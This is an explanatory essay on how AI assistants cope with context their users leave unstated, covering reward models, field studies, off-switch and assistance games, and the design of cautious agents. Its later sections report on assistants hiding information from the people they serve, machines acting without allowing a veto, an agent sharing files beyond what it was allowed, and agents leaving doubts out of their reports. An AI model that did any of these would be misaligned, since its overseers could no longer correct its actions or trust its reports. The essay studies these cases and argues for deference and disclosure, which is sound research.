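A developer can estimate the share of students who prefer the grant answer to within about 4 percentage points from 100 comparisons, and to within 0.04 points from a million. The developer becomes very sure that the share is 20 percent, but learns nothing about how much those students gain. If they gain 10 units, the assistant should mention the grant. If they gain only 2, the average value of mentioning it is −0.4, and a single policy for everyone should leave it out. Both cases produce the same comparisons, so no method of analysing them can be right in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

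Pooled choices also don't show why people disagree. If users split evenly between two answers, half may have a lasting preference for one and half for the other, everyone may be choosing inconsistently, or nobody may have a preference and people may pick an answer only because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices are compatible with all three explanations, and with many mixtures of them, however many choices a developer collects. A developer should personalise the answers in the first case, average out the noise in the second, and ask for more information in the third.

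They showed that two changes to how developers collect feedback would separate these explanations. One is to offer a "neither" option, which shows directly how many people have no preference. The other is to put the same question to the same person twice. If *τ* measures lasting disagreement, then

(how often two people disagree) − (how often one person disagrees with herself) = *τ*/2.

If 20 percent of students choose the grant answer, two randomly chosen students disagree about it 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 percent of the time. To find how much of that disagreement is lasting, subtract the rate at which students contradict themselves when asked again. If every student repeats their first answer, the difference is 32 percentage points and the disagreement is entirely lasting. If every student instead has a 20 percent chance of choosing the grant answer each time, they also contradict themselves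 32 percent of the time, and the difference is zero.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make noise look like a lasting preference. Repeated questions also cannot show whether the grant is worth 10 units or 2. Other researchers have tried to get more information from each judgment. *ResponseRank* (2025) learns from both which answer people choose and how strongly they prefer it. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that asking people to pick the best of three options can reveal how their preferences for different options are related, while asking them to compare two cannot.

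### Detecting that context is missing

Even without changing how they collect feedback, developers can get a warning that hidden context matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this by having the model estimate a distribution of values for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, each answer has a mean *m* and a spread *s*, and

P(*a* over *b*) = Φ((*m(a)* − *m(b)*) / √(*s(a)*² + *s(b)*²)),

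where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Some answers often beat excellent alternatives but also often lose to poor ones. No single score can explain that, but a wide spread can. Across all the answers, the share of variation in value that the model can explain from the answers alone is

*r*² = Var[*m*] / (Var[*m*] + E[*s*²]),

and a low *r*² suggests that something is missing.

The researchers tested this on a well-known set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 when the researchers merged the halves without giving the model labels to distinguish them, which shows that the model detected the effect of the missing labels.

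Using the distributions also made a reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on the merged data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25 percent of the time. A model that judged each answer by the low end of its distribution did so 13 percent of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent.

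A wide spread shows that some context matters but doesn't identify it. Developers also can't use a fixed level of *r*² as a warning sign, because the first version of the method gave 0.53 for the merged data and another version gave the same figure for the harmlessness data alone. Making the model cautious might not help the students either. If the model scores leaving the grant out at 0 for everyone, and the worst result of mentioning it is a bored reader at −1, a cautious model would leave it out.

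### Business advice in Kenya

These results concern reward models and don't show whether people do worse in real life when an assistant lacks information about their situation. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés. Of these owners, 322 were randomly assigned a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4, and the other 318 received links to business guides, which hardly any of them seem to have used. The assistant's instructions explained that it was advising Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources, but it had no information about any particular business except what the owner typed. The average question was about 14 words long.

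The published version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the AI assistant had no detectable effect on average revenues and profits. But it lowered performance by nearly 10 percent among businesses that had been performing below the median. It may have raised performance by over 15 percent among those above the median, though the evidence for this gain is weaker.

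Weak and strong performers asked about similar topics and received similar advice, but they acted on it differently. The typical user in each group received 15 suggestions, and the most common ones across the study, such as community engagement, market research and loyalty programmes, would suit almost any shop. In the group without the assistant, 41 percent of weak performers mentioned discounts or advertising when describing changes to their business. Otis and colleagues estimate that the assistant raised this share by 12 percentage points. It had no clear effect on the share among strong performers, who more often described changes suited to their own business. One found a backup power source for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

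These findings fit the idea of hidden context. A discount can bring in new customers, but it simply loses money if the existing customers would have paid full price. The researchers also trained a model to predict from an owner's messages whether the business was a strong or a weak performer. It was right 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group. The assistant probably couldn't distinguish the two groups either, so it could not have adjusted its advice to suit weak performers. But fewer than 300 people sent messages, so the model may have missed a modest difference between the groups.

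Otis and colleagues favour another explanation, that strong performers were better at choosing among the suggestions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* likewise reports that every owner received both generic and more tailored suggestions, and that the groups differed in which they acted on. Hidden context could still play a part, because an owner who rejects a bad discount may be using local knowledge that the assistant lacks. But strong performers may also have had better business judgement in general, or more money to carry out their ideas. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to give some owners an assistant that knew much more about their business. Their analysis of what people wrote was also exploratory.

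In customer support, where novices gained most, everyone did the same narrow job, so following the assistant's advice was usually sensible. The Kenyan owners could ask about anything and had to work out which answers applied to them. Newer models would probably give better advice than GPT-4 did, but they would still have only the information an owner gave them.

### Writing suggestions in India and the United States

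Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied a case in which the missing context was the user's culture. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

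The first food the model suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first public figure it suggested never matched the one the participant eventually wrote about. When the researchers tried the model before the study, it offered Indian suggestions once the text contained some Indian context, so it had the relevant knowledge but did not use it without that context.

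Indians and Americans both wrote faster with the suggestions, and the time saved did not differ significantly between the groups. Indians accepted 25 percent of the suggestions in an average task and Americans 19 percent, but Indians gained less speed from each one. Indians also edited suggestions in slightly more of their tasks, 63.5 percent against 59.4 percent. Agarwal and colleagues report this last difference as highly significant, but their test treats 100 resamples of the same tasks as independent data, so the difference may well be due to chance.

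The suggestions also made Indian and American writing more alike. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6 percent of the time without AI suggestions and 83.5 percent with them. For the emails alone, where the task involved nothing specific to a culture, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Essays from the same country also became more alike, so part of the increase in similarity was a general effect of the suggestions. But the suggestions moved Indian writing towards the usual American style more than they moved American writing towards the usual Indian style.

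Grammar correction alone probably doesn't explain the change in Indian participants' writing, because the researchers found that the AI's suggestions reduced grammatical errors by a similar amount in both groups. There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. None of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI named sushi as their favourite food, while three of the 36 who wrote with it did. The share who wrote about Christmas was only slightly higher with AI (13.9 percent) than without it (12.5 percent).

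The experiment shows that a model's default can suit one group better than another, but not that pooled feedback caused this. GPT-4o may have suggested pizza because its original training text contained a lot of writing by Americans, though the Indian user gets the same suggestion whichever stage of training caused it.

Broader measurements of cultural bias are less reliable. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites Khan and colleagues, who found that surveys of a model's cultural values can give unstable results that depend on the test's design. A low score for one country may therefore be weak evidence of how well an assistant serves people there. An assistant can also misread groups within a country. Li describes a study by Bergman and colleagues in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from its developers' rules.

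### Reward models for individual users

The most direct remedy is to give the reward model information about the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a version in which the model receives some of the user's earlier choices along with each request and answer. It can then learn to score answers differently for each person without knowing their income or nationality.

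Learning everything about each user separately would take too much data, so many methods assume that people care about the same features to different degrees:

*r*(user, *a*) = Σ_*k* *w_k*(user) × *f_k*(*a*).

Here *f_k*(*a*) measures how much of feature *k* an answer has, and *w_k* is how much this user cares about it. The developer learns the features from all users and needs only a few choices from a new user to estimate the weights. The central argument of *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) is that this works only if the training data include people who differ in the right ways. If hardly any students in the data care about the cost of college, the model may never learn a feature for cost. It then cannot learn from a low-income student's choices that she cares about cost, because it has no weight for cost to adjust.

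Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, tested whether personalisation methods help people unlike the majority. They compared eight methods on three datasets, one of which uses eight existing reward models as simulated users. One of these simulated users agreed with the majority on only 33 percent of comparisons. A model trained on everybody's choices failed to predict this user's preferences, while a model trained on that user alone succeeded. A personalised model that combined shared and individual patterns was only partly successful, even though it had the best average accuracy. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore choose a method that served this user worse than the simpler individual model did.

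Training a separate model for each user takes a lot of data. The method that adapted best to new users came close to the accuracy of these individual models with only 30 to 300 comparisons from each person, but Dong and colleagues rate it as failing to protect minority users. Borrowing the model of the most similar existing user was hardly better than using the pooled model. Personalisation also lowered scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20 percent. Unlike the harm that stored notes about a user can do, this harm comes from training that changes the model itself.

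The largest benefits came from artificial data. Two of the three datasets use simulated users whose preferences are perfectly consistent, unlike those of real people. The third contains judgments of summaries from the five people who rated the most. These raters agreed with the majority 81 to 87 percent of the time, and nearly all the methods performed about equally well on this dataset. Five people doing the same paid task may differ much less than the users of a popular assistant, so this result does not show that personalisation is unnecessary.

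*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from real users' questions. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one answer that met the user's personal requirements and another that avoided them, and people checked that both were otherwise good. The best reward model chose the answer that met the requirements 75.94 percent of the time in its strongest subject. Models trained specifically for personalisation did worse than the best general ones. Their top score was 67.6 percent, and one of them scored close to chance.

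These scores are hard to interpret. In the main test, the general models received no information about the user, so they could succeed only where personal requirements overlapped with what most people want. The personalised models were at a disadvantage because the dataset has only one question per user, and some of these models need several. Human raters also found the wrong answers slightly less helpful, giving them between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with about 4.9 for the right answers, so a model could sometimes choose correctly without knowing anything about the user. Results also vary greatly between tests. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports about 94 percent accuracy on two benchmarks for a model that reasons about personal preferences before scoring, while ordinary reward models that only output a score stayed below 70 percent.

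Newer methods try to learn each user's preferences from very few examples. *FSPO* (2025) trains a model on the choices of simulated users, then adapts it to each real person using their comparisons of a small fixed set of answers. *FaST* (2025) gives everyone the same short questionnaire and uses the replies to learn which features of an answer each person likes. The paper suggests that this could especially help under-represented users, but it relied heavily on language models to judge the personalised answers and leaves a study with real users to future work.

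How well a few examples work depends on which ones they are. For a student who needs a grant, a single comparison would be enough if it were about paying for college. But if only one comparison in 500 touches on financial aid, 30 comparisons chosen at random have about a 6 percent chance of including one. A questionnaire can include the subject on purpose, but only if whoever writes it already knows that some students need financial aid.

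## Acting when part of the context stays unknown

No matter how an assistant learns about the café, it will have to act without knowing all of the manager's context. The gaps may do little harm if the assistant is weak, because it makes only modest changes to what she already had. A stronger assistant searches harder for ways to meet the goal she stated, and it will often find ones that sacrifice something she cares about but did not mention.

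Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this leaves people worse off. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and gives a machine a goal that covers only some of them. She wants more of every feature, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. They proved that if the machine keeps raising its score until it settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. As long as an omitted feature still uses some resources, the machine can score higher by moving them to the features its goal covers.

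This can be harmless, so they also proved when it must end badly. Two conditions matter:

- A large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad for her. This tends to hold when each feature has diminishing returns, so that trades which help at first stop being worthwhile.
- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough. However low a level of welfare you name, the machine will eventually push her below it if that feature has a low enough minimum.

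Suppose the café's staff have 100 hours a week to divide between serving and cleaning. Each activity is worth 10 ln(*h*) points to the manager, where *h* is the number of hours it gets. She asks the assistant for better service and doesn't mention cleaning.

| Hours serving | Hours cleaning | Assistant's score (service only) | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 34.0 | 76.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 39.1 | 78.2 |
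| 90 | 10 | 45.0 | 68.0 |
| 99 | 1 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 46.0 | 23.0 |

The first 20 hours that the assistant moves from cleaning to service make her better off. After it has moved 90, service can gain only about one more point, but each tenfold cut in cleaning lowers her total by another 23. An assistant too weak to get past the second row would look excellent, and she couldn't tell from its record that a stronger one would harm her. Her losses grow without limit only in the model. In a real café, an inspector would close the place long before cleaning fell to six minutes a week, though that would still be bad for her.

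One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is for the machine to leave every unmentioned feature as it found it. Any gain in its score is then a real gain for the person. In the example, the assistant would keep all 70 hours of cleaning and could only make better use of the other 30, so the manager would be safe but would miss the improvement in the second row. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that a machine would find it hard to avoid affecting a large set of features that nobody has listed.

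The other remedy is for the person to check the results regularly and either change the goal or switch the machine off. This guarantees nothing if the machine might wreck an omitted feature for a tiny gain, so this approach assumes that the machine never wastes resources. The person should then name the features where a little more of the resource would do her the most good at that moment, and the machine must not change things too quickly between checks.

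Combining the remedies converges on the best possible state. At each check, the person names the features where resources are doing the most and the least good, and the machine holds everything else fixed. This is demanding for the person, because she has to notice every feature that matters and judge how much it matters now.

### Letting the person veto

The case for leaving the last word with the person comes from assistance games, formal models in which a person and a machine share one goal that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a very simple one. The machine has an action in mind that is worth *U* to the person, and it does not know *U*. It can act at once, do nothing (worth 0), or propose the action and let her veto it. If she knows *U* and chooses sensibly, she allows the action only when *U* is positive, so proposing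 it is worth E[max(*U*, 0)] on average. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0,

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Deferring is therefore at least as good as either alternative, as long as it has no downside of its own. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, while deferring is worth 7 because she blocks the action whenever it would be bad.

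People also make mistakes. If she misjudges the action with probability *e*, whether it is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

This falls to 1 when *e* is 6/13, or about 0.46, so in this example it is worth consulting someone who is only slightly better than a coin toss. A constant error rate is probably too pessimistic, because people are less likely to get a decision wrong when a lot depends on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with the choice formula used in preference learning. With *β* at 0.2, she would block the good action 12 percent of the time and allow the bad one 2 percent of the time. Deferring would be worth about 6.1.

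The margin shrinks quickly as the machine becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of a good outcome at 99 percent, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so acting is better once she errs more than about 2 percent of the time. Acting without deferring can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

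But the calculation uses the machine's own estimate of its uncertainty, so, like the rule for asking questions, it misses whatever the machine hasn't considered. An assistant that has never considered a lease will calculate no benefit from a veto, only the risk that the manager might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, a machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

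### When each side knows something the other does not

The off-switch game also assumes the person can tell what the action would do. The manager can veto a nine o'clock opening because she knows her lease. If a rota takes someone over a limit in an employment contract that only the assistant has read, her veto is much less useful.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example. A woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

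| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "shall I run it?", her best reply is yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which averages 1 point. They average 1.75 if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code. So always deferring is not the best plan, even when asking carries no penalty and the person is perfectly rational. But "shall I run it?" doesn't tell her which version the code needs. If the assistant asked "shall I run this code, which only works on version 2.0?", she could decide correctly every time, and they would average 2.

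Garber and colleagues prove that whoever knows everything the other knows can safely make the decision alone, even if neither knows the full situation. If one side can tell the other everything it has seen, the other can also safely decide alone. Less intuitively, when neither condition holds, giving the person more information or adding a narrow channel of communication can mean that the best joint plan has the assistant defer less often. These proofs assume that both sides follow that plan perfectly, but a busy manager who has never discussed a plan with her assistant will not.

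A question also has to come across as a warning when it is one. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf at speed. This is worth 430 points to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket has given way. The robot's sensors show a broken bracket. The operator cannot see it and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a hazard, so on her estimate the action is worth

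0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

She would approve it. If she treats questions as routine, asking loses 100 points for her time and changes nothing, so the robot goes ahead and brings down the stack. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has seen a problem, she stops it and they lose only the 100 points. The café's assistant can avoid this problem by including its reason for asking. "Can I publish this rota?" is likely to get a quick yes, so a better question is "This rota puts Omar over the hours in his contract. Can I publish it?"

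Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even a perfectly aligned assistant might hide information, and they find three reasons why. First, hiding one thing can be the assistant's only way of signalling another. Second, hiding information can test what the person wants. For example, an assistant might conceal the wage totals of two rotas to find out which shifts the manager prefers. Third, some people make worse decisions when they have more information to take in. The second reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant her preferences, but a manager can do this only for the preferences she is able to state.

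Finding the best joint plan in such games is computationally infeasible in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for the person and the assistant to learn a fairly good plan over many rounds. Over *T* rounds, their total shortfall from about 63 percent of the best achievable value grows roughly as *T*^(3/4), or as √*T* if they agree beforehand what the person's actions mean to the assistant. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is one-tenth as large with that agreement. A monthly rota gives only twelve rounds a year, so the manager cannot rely on repetition alone.

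### Gaps in contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a machine's goal with an employment contract. Economists have long accepted that nobody can write a complete contract, one that specifies what the worker should do and earn in every possible situation. The parties cannot foresee every situation, writing down all the ones they do foresee costs too much, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same argument to language models.

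Contracts work despite their gaps because people fill the gaps using what they know from outside the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would still walk around the vase, because she knows that a court, her employer or her own conscience would hold her responsible for breaking it. In effect, her contract contains an implied term about vases. Lawyers have a related idea called implied authority, under which an agent may do what the principal evidently intended but didn't spell out. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares this idea with the problem of aligning a machine that has an imperfectly specified goal.

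A developer could try to build such terms into the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this is as hopeless as writing the complete contract, because the terms change with the situation. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, the worker should break the vase if she must, but perhaps not if the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods. They argue that a machine must be able to work out what the people around it would condemn.

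Language models can already infer some kinds of missing context well. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked people and language models to infer from the rest of the contract how the hidden term would settle a dispute. In one dispute, an artist had to cancel a concert after a fall, and the hidden clause gave the booking agency its full commission unless the agency had been grossly negligent. Across three disputes with four possible answers each, ordinary people were right 55 percent of the time, lawyers 59 percent and language models 88 percent.

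Some of this was easier than it sounds, because another clause in the concert contract already stated that a cancellation would not affect the agency's right to commission. The models were also nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual, which was still better than any group of people. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of each contract. On this evidence, an assistant is likely to assume correctly that the manager must pay the minimum wage, though she will never mention it, but less likely to guess that her landlord wants the doors open by seven.

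### Rules that exist in only one workplace

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether models can learn rules they could not have known in advance. It uses 50 invented, arbitrary rules, such as leaving only by a certain door, queueing in a zigzag, or visiting a marked area before sitting down. A model controls a newcomer in a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing shop, where six to ten people in all are going about their business. The simulation lets people break the rule, but immediately marks whoever does with a red cross. The newcomer spends 200 steps watching and moving about, then has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule once.

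Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 percent of these tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 percent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7 percent, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule. The best human attempts at 25 of the rules succeeded 88 percent of the time, which slightly overstates typical human performance because it counts only the best performer on each rule.

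The models learned mostly from their own mistakes, less from seeing others break the rule, and hardly at all from seeing others keep it. GPT-5.6 Sol once inferred that nobody could go near a member of another group, and it kept to this after seeing 173 such moves go unpunished. It dropped this rule only after one of its own moves was punished with a red cross. By contrast, many people in the study reported learning mainly by watching others. Training a small model on similar rules raised its success rate from 0 to 13.7 percent, but did not teach it to learn from other people's behaviour.

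Both companies have since released stronger models. Real workplaces are also easier to learn than this one in some ways, because rules usually have reasons that help a newcomer guess them, and a newcomer can ask. They are harder in other ways, because colleagues seldom object to every breach immediately, and they will soon tire of an assistant that has to offend them in order to learn.

Tests with more natural requirements support the same conclusion. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models simple requests with unstated requirements, such as protecting someone's privacy, that a model could discover by exploring a simulated environment. The best model met the requirements in 48.3 percent of 205 scenarios. In *NormAct* (2026), which tests agents on physical tasks, information about the scene in front of the agent helped it comply more than looking up general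 norms did. For the café, last year's rotas would probably be more useful than a guide to good scheduling.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a large technology company put into the chats and documents of more than 20 teams. The agent treated every file as current, so it mistook differences between drafts for errors and left comments that took up a morning of developers' time. It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. When someone remarked that a poster was coming along well, it shared the unfinished poster with the whole team, because it treated access to the folder as permission to share. Some of the 17 people interviewed found the agent very useful, and the interviews do not show how often such mistakes happened. But the agent broke rules that nobody had written down and that hardly anyone would have thought to explain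 to a new colleague.

### Making mistakes easy to see and undo

If some rules will stay unknown until the assistant breaks them, it should act so that breaking one does little damage. Three habits follow from the arguments above.

The first approach is to leave alone whatever the principal did not mention, a remedy analysed by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Nobody can follow this literally, because any rota that saves money changes something. But the assistant can prefer small changes that clearly serve the request, such as trimming quiet afternoons, over large ones, such as a new opening hour. This saves £600 instead of the £2,000 the manager wanted, so the assistant should tell her and name the larger changes that would save more. It should also stop when it reaches 10 percent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a similar lesson from economics. A school may do better to pay teachers a fixed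 salary than to reward test scores, because strong incentives for measurable results take effort away from work the school can't measure.

The second habit is to take reversible steps first. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes according to what happens if new information shows that they were wrong:

- Some change nothing, like reading the till records.
- Some have an exact inverse, like editing a draft rota.
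- Some have no inverse, but the agent can make up for them at a cost. If it has sent staff the wrong rota, it can send a correction and an apology.
- Some are permanent, like telling a barista that she has lost her job.

Once an agent has taken a step of the third or fourth kind, planning cannot remove the negative consequences. Developers can only redesign the tools or postpone such steps.

Suppose the manager could undo the earlier gamble (+10 or −20) whenever it went wrong, leaving a loss of 2 instead of 20. Acting at once would then be worth 7 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4 instead of 1, nearly as much as letting her veto it. If she noticed only half of the failures in time, it would be worth 3.7. Reversibility therefore helps only if she finds out about the failure in time, which is why the third habit is stating assumptions.

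In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine these ideas into a standard for when an agent may act. Every request rests on claims, for example that only one reservation matches the name "Sophia Silva". For each claim, the agent should see that it holds, get the user's answer on it, or tell the user about the doubt while she can still undo the action. Similarly, human agents ordinarily have no legal authority to act when they should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations.

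Researchers tested 36 somewhat older agents and three of the newest on tasks such as "cancel that reservation." The actions were irreversible, but the agents could search the records before acting. The table shows how often the agents went ahead with the action.

| Reservations that match | What the search showed | Older agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
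| Two | Only the first | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | Only the first, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |

When the search listed both reservations, the older agents went ahead only 20 percent of the time. The newest models are much more careful, but only when something hints at a second reservation. If the search results look the same whether there is one reservation or two, no agent can be more careful when there are two until it asks.

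Instructions and tools both affected how the agents acted. Adding one line that told the older agents to do only what the user's words authorised cut how often they acted when the count was two from 54 to 9 percent. It also made most of them much less willing to act when there was only one reservation and no reason to hesitate. Better tools can avoid that side effect. In a simulated shop with two customers of the same name and postcode, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations when the search returned the wrong customer first. With a search that also checked the street, they completed nearly as many tasks as when there was only one such customer.

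It can also help if the user states her assumptions. When a user asked an agent to delete something and wrongly added "it is empty", the older agents checked the claim against the records. They went ahead 28 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent when she left the claim out. But when she said "there is only one reservation" and there were two, they acted 78 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent without the claim.

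The result on reversibility is less encouraging. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the older agents a way to undo the action, those that had been holding back acted more often. Of the 12 that went ahead despite a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those cases. The undo option did not make the agents more open about their doubts, so a developer who adds one should also require the agent to report what it was unsure about.

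Agents' ordinary reports leave out a great deal. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked 4,799 questions about the state of 37 programming tasks, including failed attempts and unresolved risks. Readers with the agent's full record could answer 92.7 percent of them, while readers with only its reports could answer 52.0 percent. The agents answered 93.6 percent when asked, so they had information that their reports left out. The most common problem was that a report mentioned the matter but gave too little detail. An assistant that reports "I made some assumptions about opening hours" would be making the same mistake. "I assumed you are free to open at nine" is about as short, and it lets the manager see at once that the assumption is wrong.

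Neither experiment tested whether people catch more mistakes when an agent states its assumptions. People might well not read a long list, and Zheng and colleagues found that people checked recommendations less carefully after answering questions about their preferences. The assistant should probably start with the few assumptions that would do the most damage if false. It cannot state an assumption it does not know it is making, but it can list every change it made, such as "this rota opens at nine instead of seven", even if it does not know which changes matter.

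## Whether to move the knowledge or the decision

Questions, records and notes all bring the café manager's knowledge to the assistant so that it can decide. The alternative is to leave the decision with her and bring her the assistant's knowledge. In the slides for *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) give organisations the rule "Co-locate knowledge and decision-making", which doesn't specify which of the two should move. Hayek wanted to move the decision because he thought the knowledge was too hard to send.

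### Information that is costly to move

In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the cost of getting it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Tacit knowledge is sticky by this definition, and so is information that its owner charges for or that the recipient lacks the background to use.

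Information can also be sticky because there is a lot of it and nobody knows which part matters. Von Hippel quotes a scientist, interviewed by Collins, on why it is hard to copy a gravitational wave detector. The way a colleague glued one component might turn out to be critical, and he might forget to mention that his technician always weighs it down with a copy of a physics journal. Mentioning this would take five seconds, but to be sure of including it, he would have to describe everything that happens in his laboratory.

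Von Hippel and a colleague found the same problem in 27 breakdowns of machines that assemble circuit boards. None of the facts the engineers needed was hard to send from the factory to their development lab, but they could not tell which facts they needed without working in the factory. Work on a breakdown moved between the two sites about twice on average, and as many as seven times. Similarly, a Danish bakery developing a frozen cake for a British food retailer sent five successive versions over three months. The retailer baked and tasted them, and the bakery adjusted the recipe.

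An assistant that drafts a rota and waits for corrections works like the bakery. Each round moves a small result, such as a cake or a rota, instead of everything either side knows. If the rounds take too much effort, people can divide the task so that each part needs knowledge from only one place. Where they divide it matters a lot. Two companies can design an aircraft fairly independently if one takes the body and the other the engine, but if they split the plane into front and back halves, almost any change by one forces changes on the other.

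### Customers who designed their own chips

Makers of custom computer chips used to develop them in repeated rounds with the customer. The customer described what the chip had to do, the maker's engineers designed it, and the factory produced an expensive prototype. The customer tested it, usually found faults in the chip or in the original description, and sent it back.

The solution was to split the design in two. The maker designed a standard grid of unconnected circuit elements, which required knowing the factory in detail but nothing about the customer. The customer then designed the wiring that joined those elements into a working circuit, which required knowing what the chip was for. To make this possible, the maker supplied software that allowed only circuits the factory could produce and simulated each design so that customers could find their own mistakes. Von Hippel (2005) reports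 in the book chapter *Application* that such toolkits cut development time by two-thirds or more for chips of similar complexity.

The chip makers made their own knowledge easier to transfer and gave up trying to understand their customers' needs in detail. Von Hippel explains this choice by how often each kind of knowledge is used. Suppose it costs £500 to explain the factory's limits to a customer and £500 to explain the customer's needs to the factory. With 1,000 customers, the maker can save up to £500,000 by putting the factory's limits into software once. A customer who needs one chip can save at most £500 by finding a better way to explain what it is for.

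By the same reasoning, it makes sense to build general knowledge of wage rules and scheduling into a tool, since every café needs it, and to leave knowledge of Priya and Tom with the one manager who has it. The lease is an intermediate case because it matters to only one café but comes up every month, so a note about it soon saves more effort than it takes to write. Chip customers usually had a new purpose for each chip, so they gained less from recording the previous purpose.

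### Drafts, menus and tools

An assistant can leave a decision with the manager by giving her a draft to edit, a menu of options or a tool. These differ in how much she can find out before she commits. Von Hippel criticises websites that let customers "design" a computer by picking parts from lists, because nobody can test the result before paying. He imagines a car buyer who chooses wide tyres from a picture and discovers on delivery that the car no longer fits in the garage. A menu of three rotas has the same weakness if it shows only the names and the total cost.

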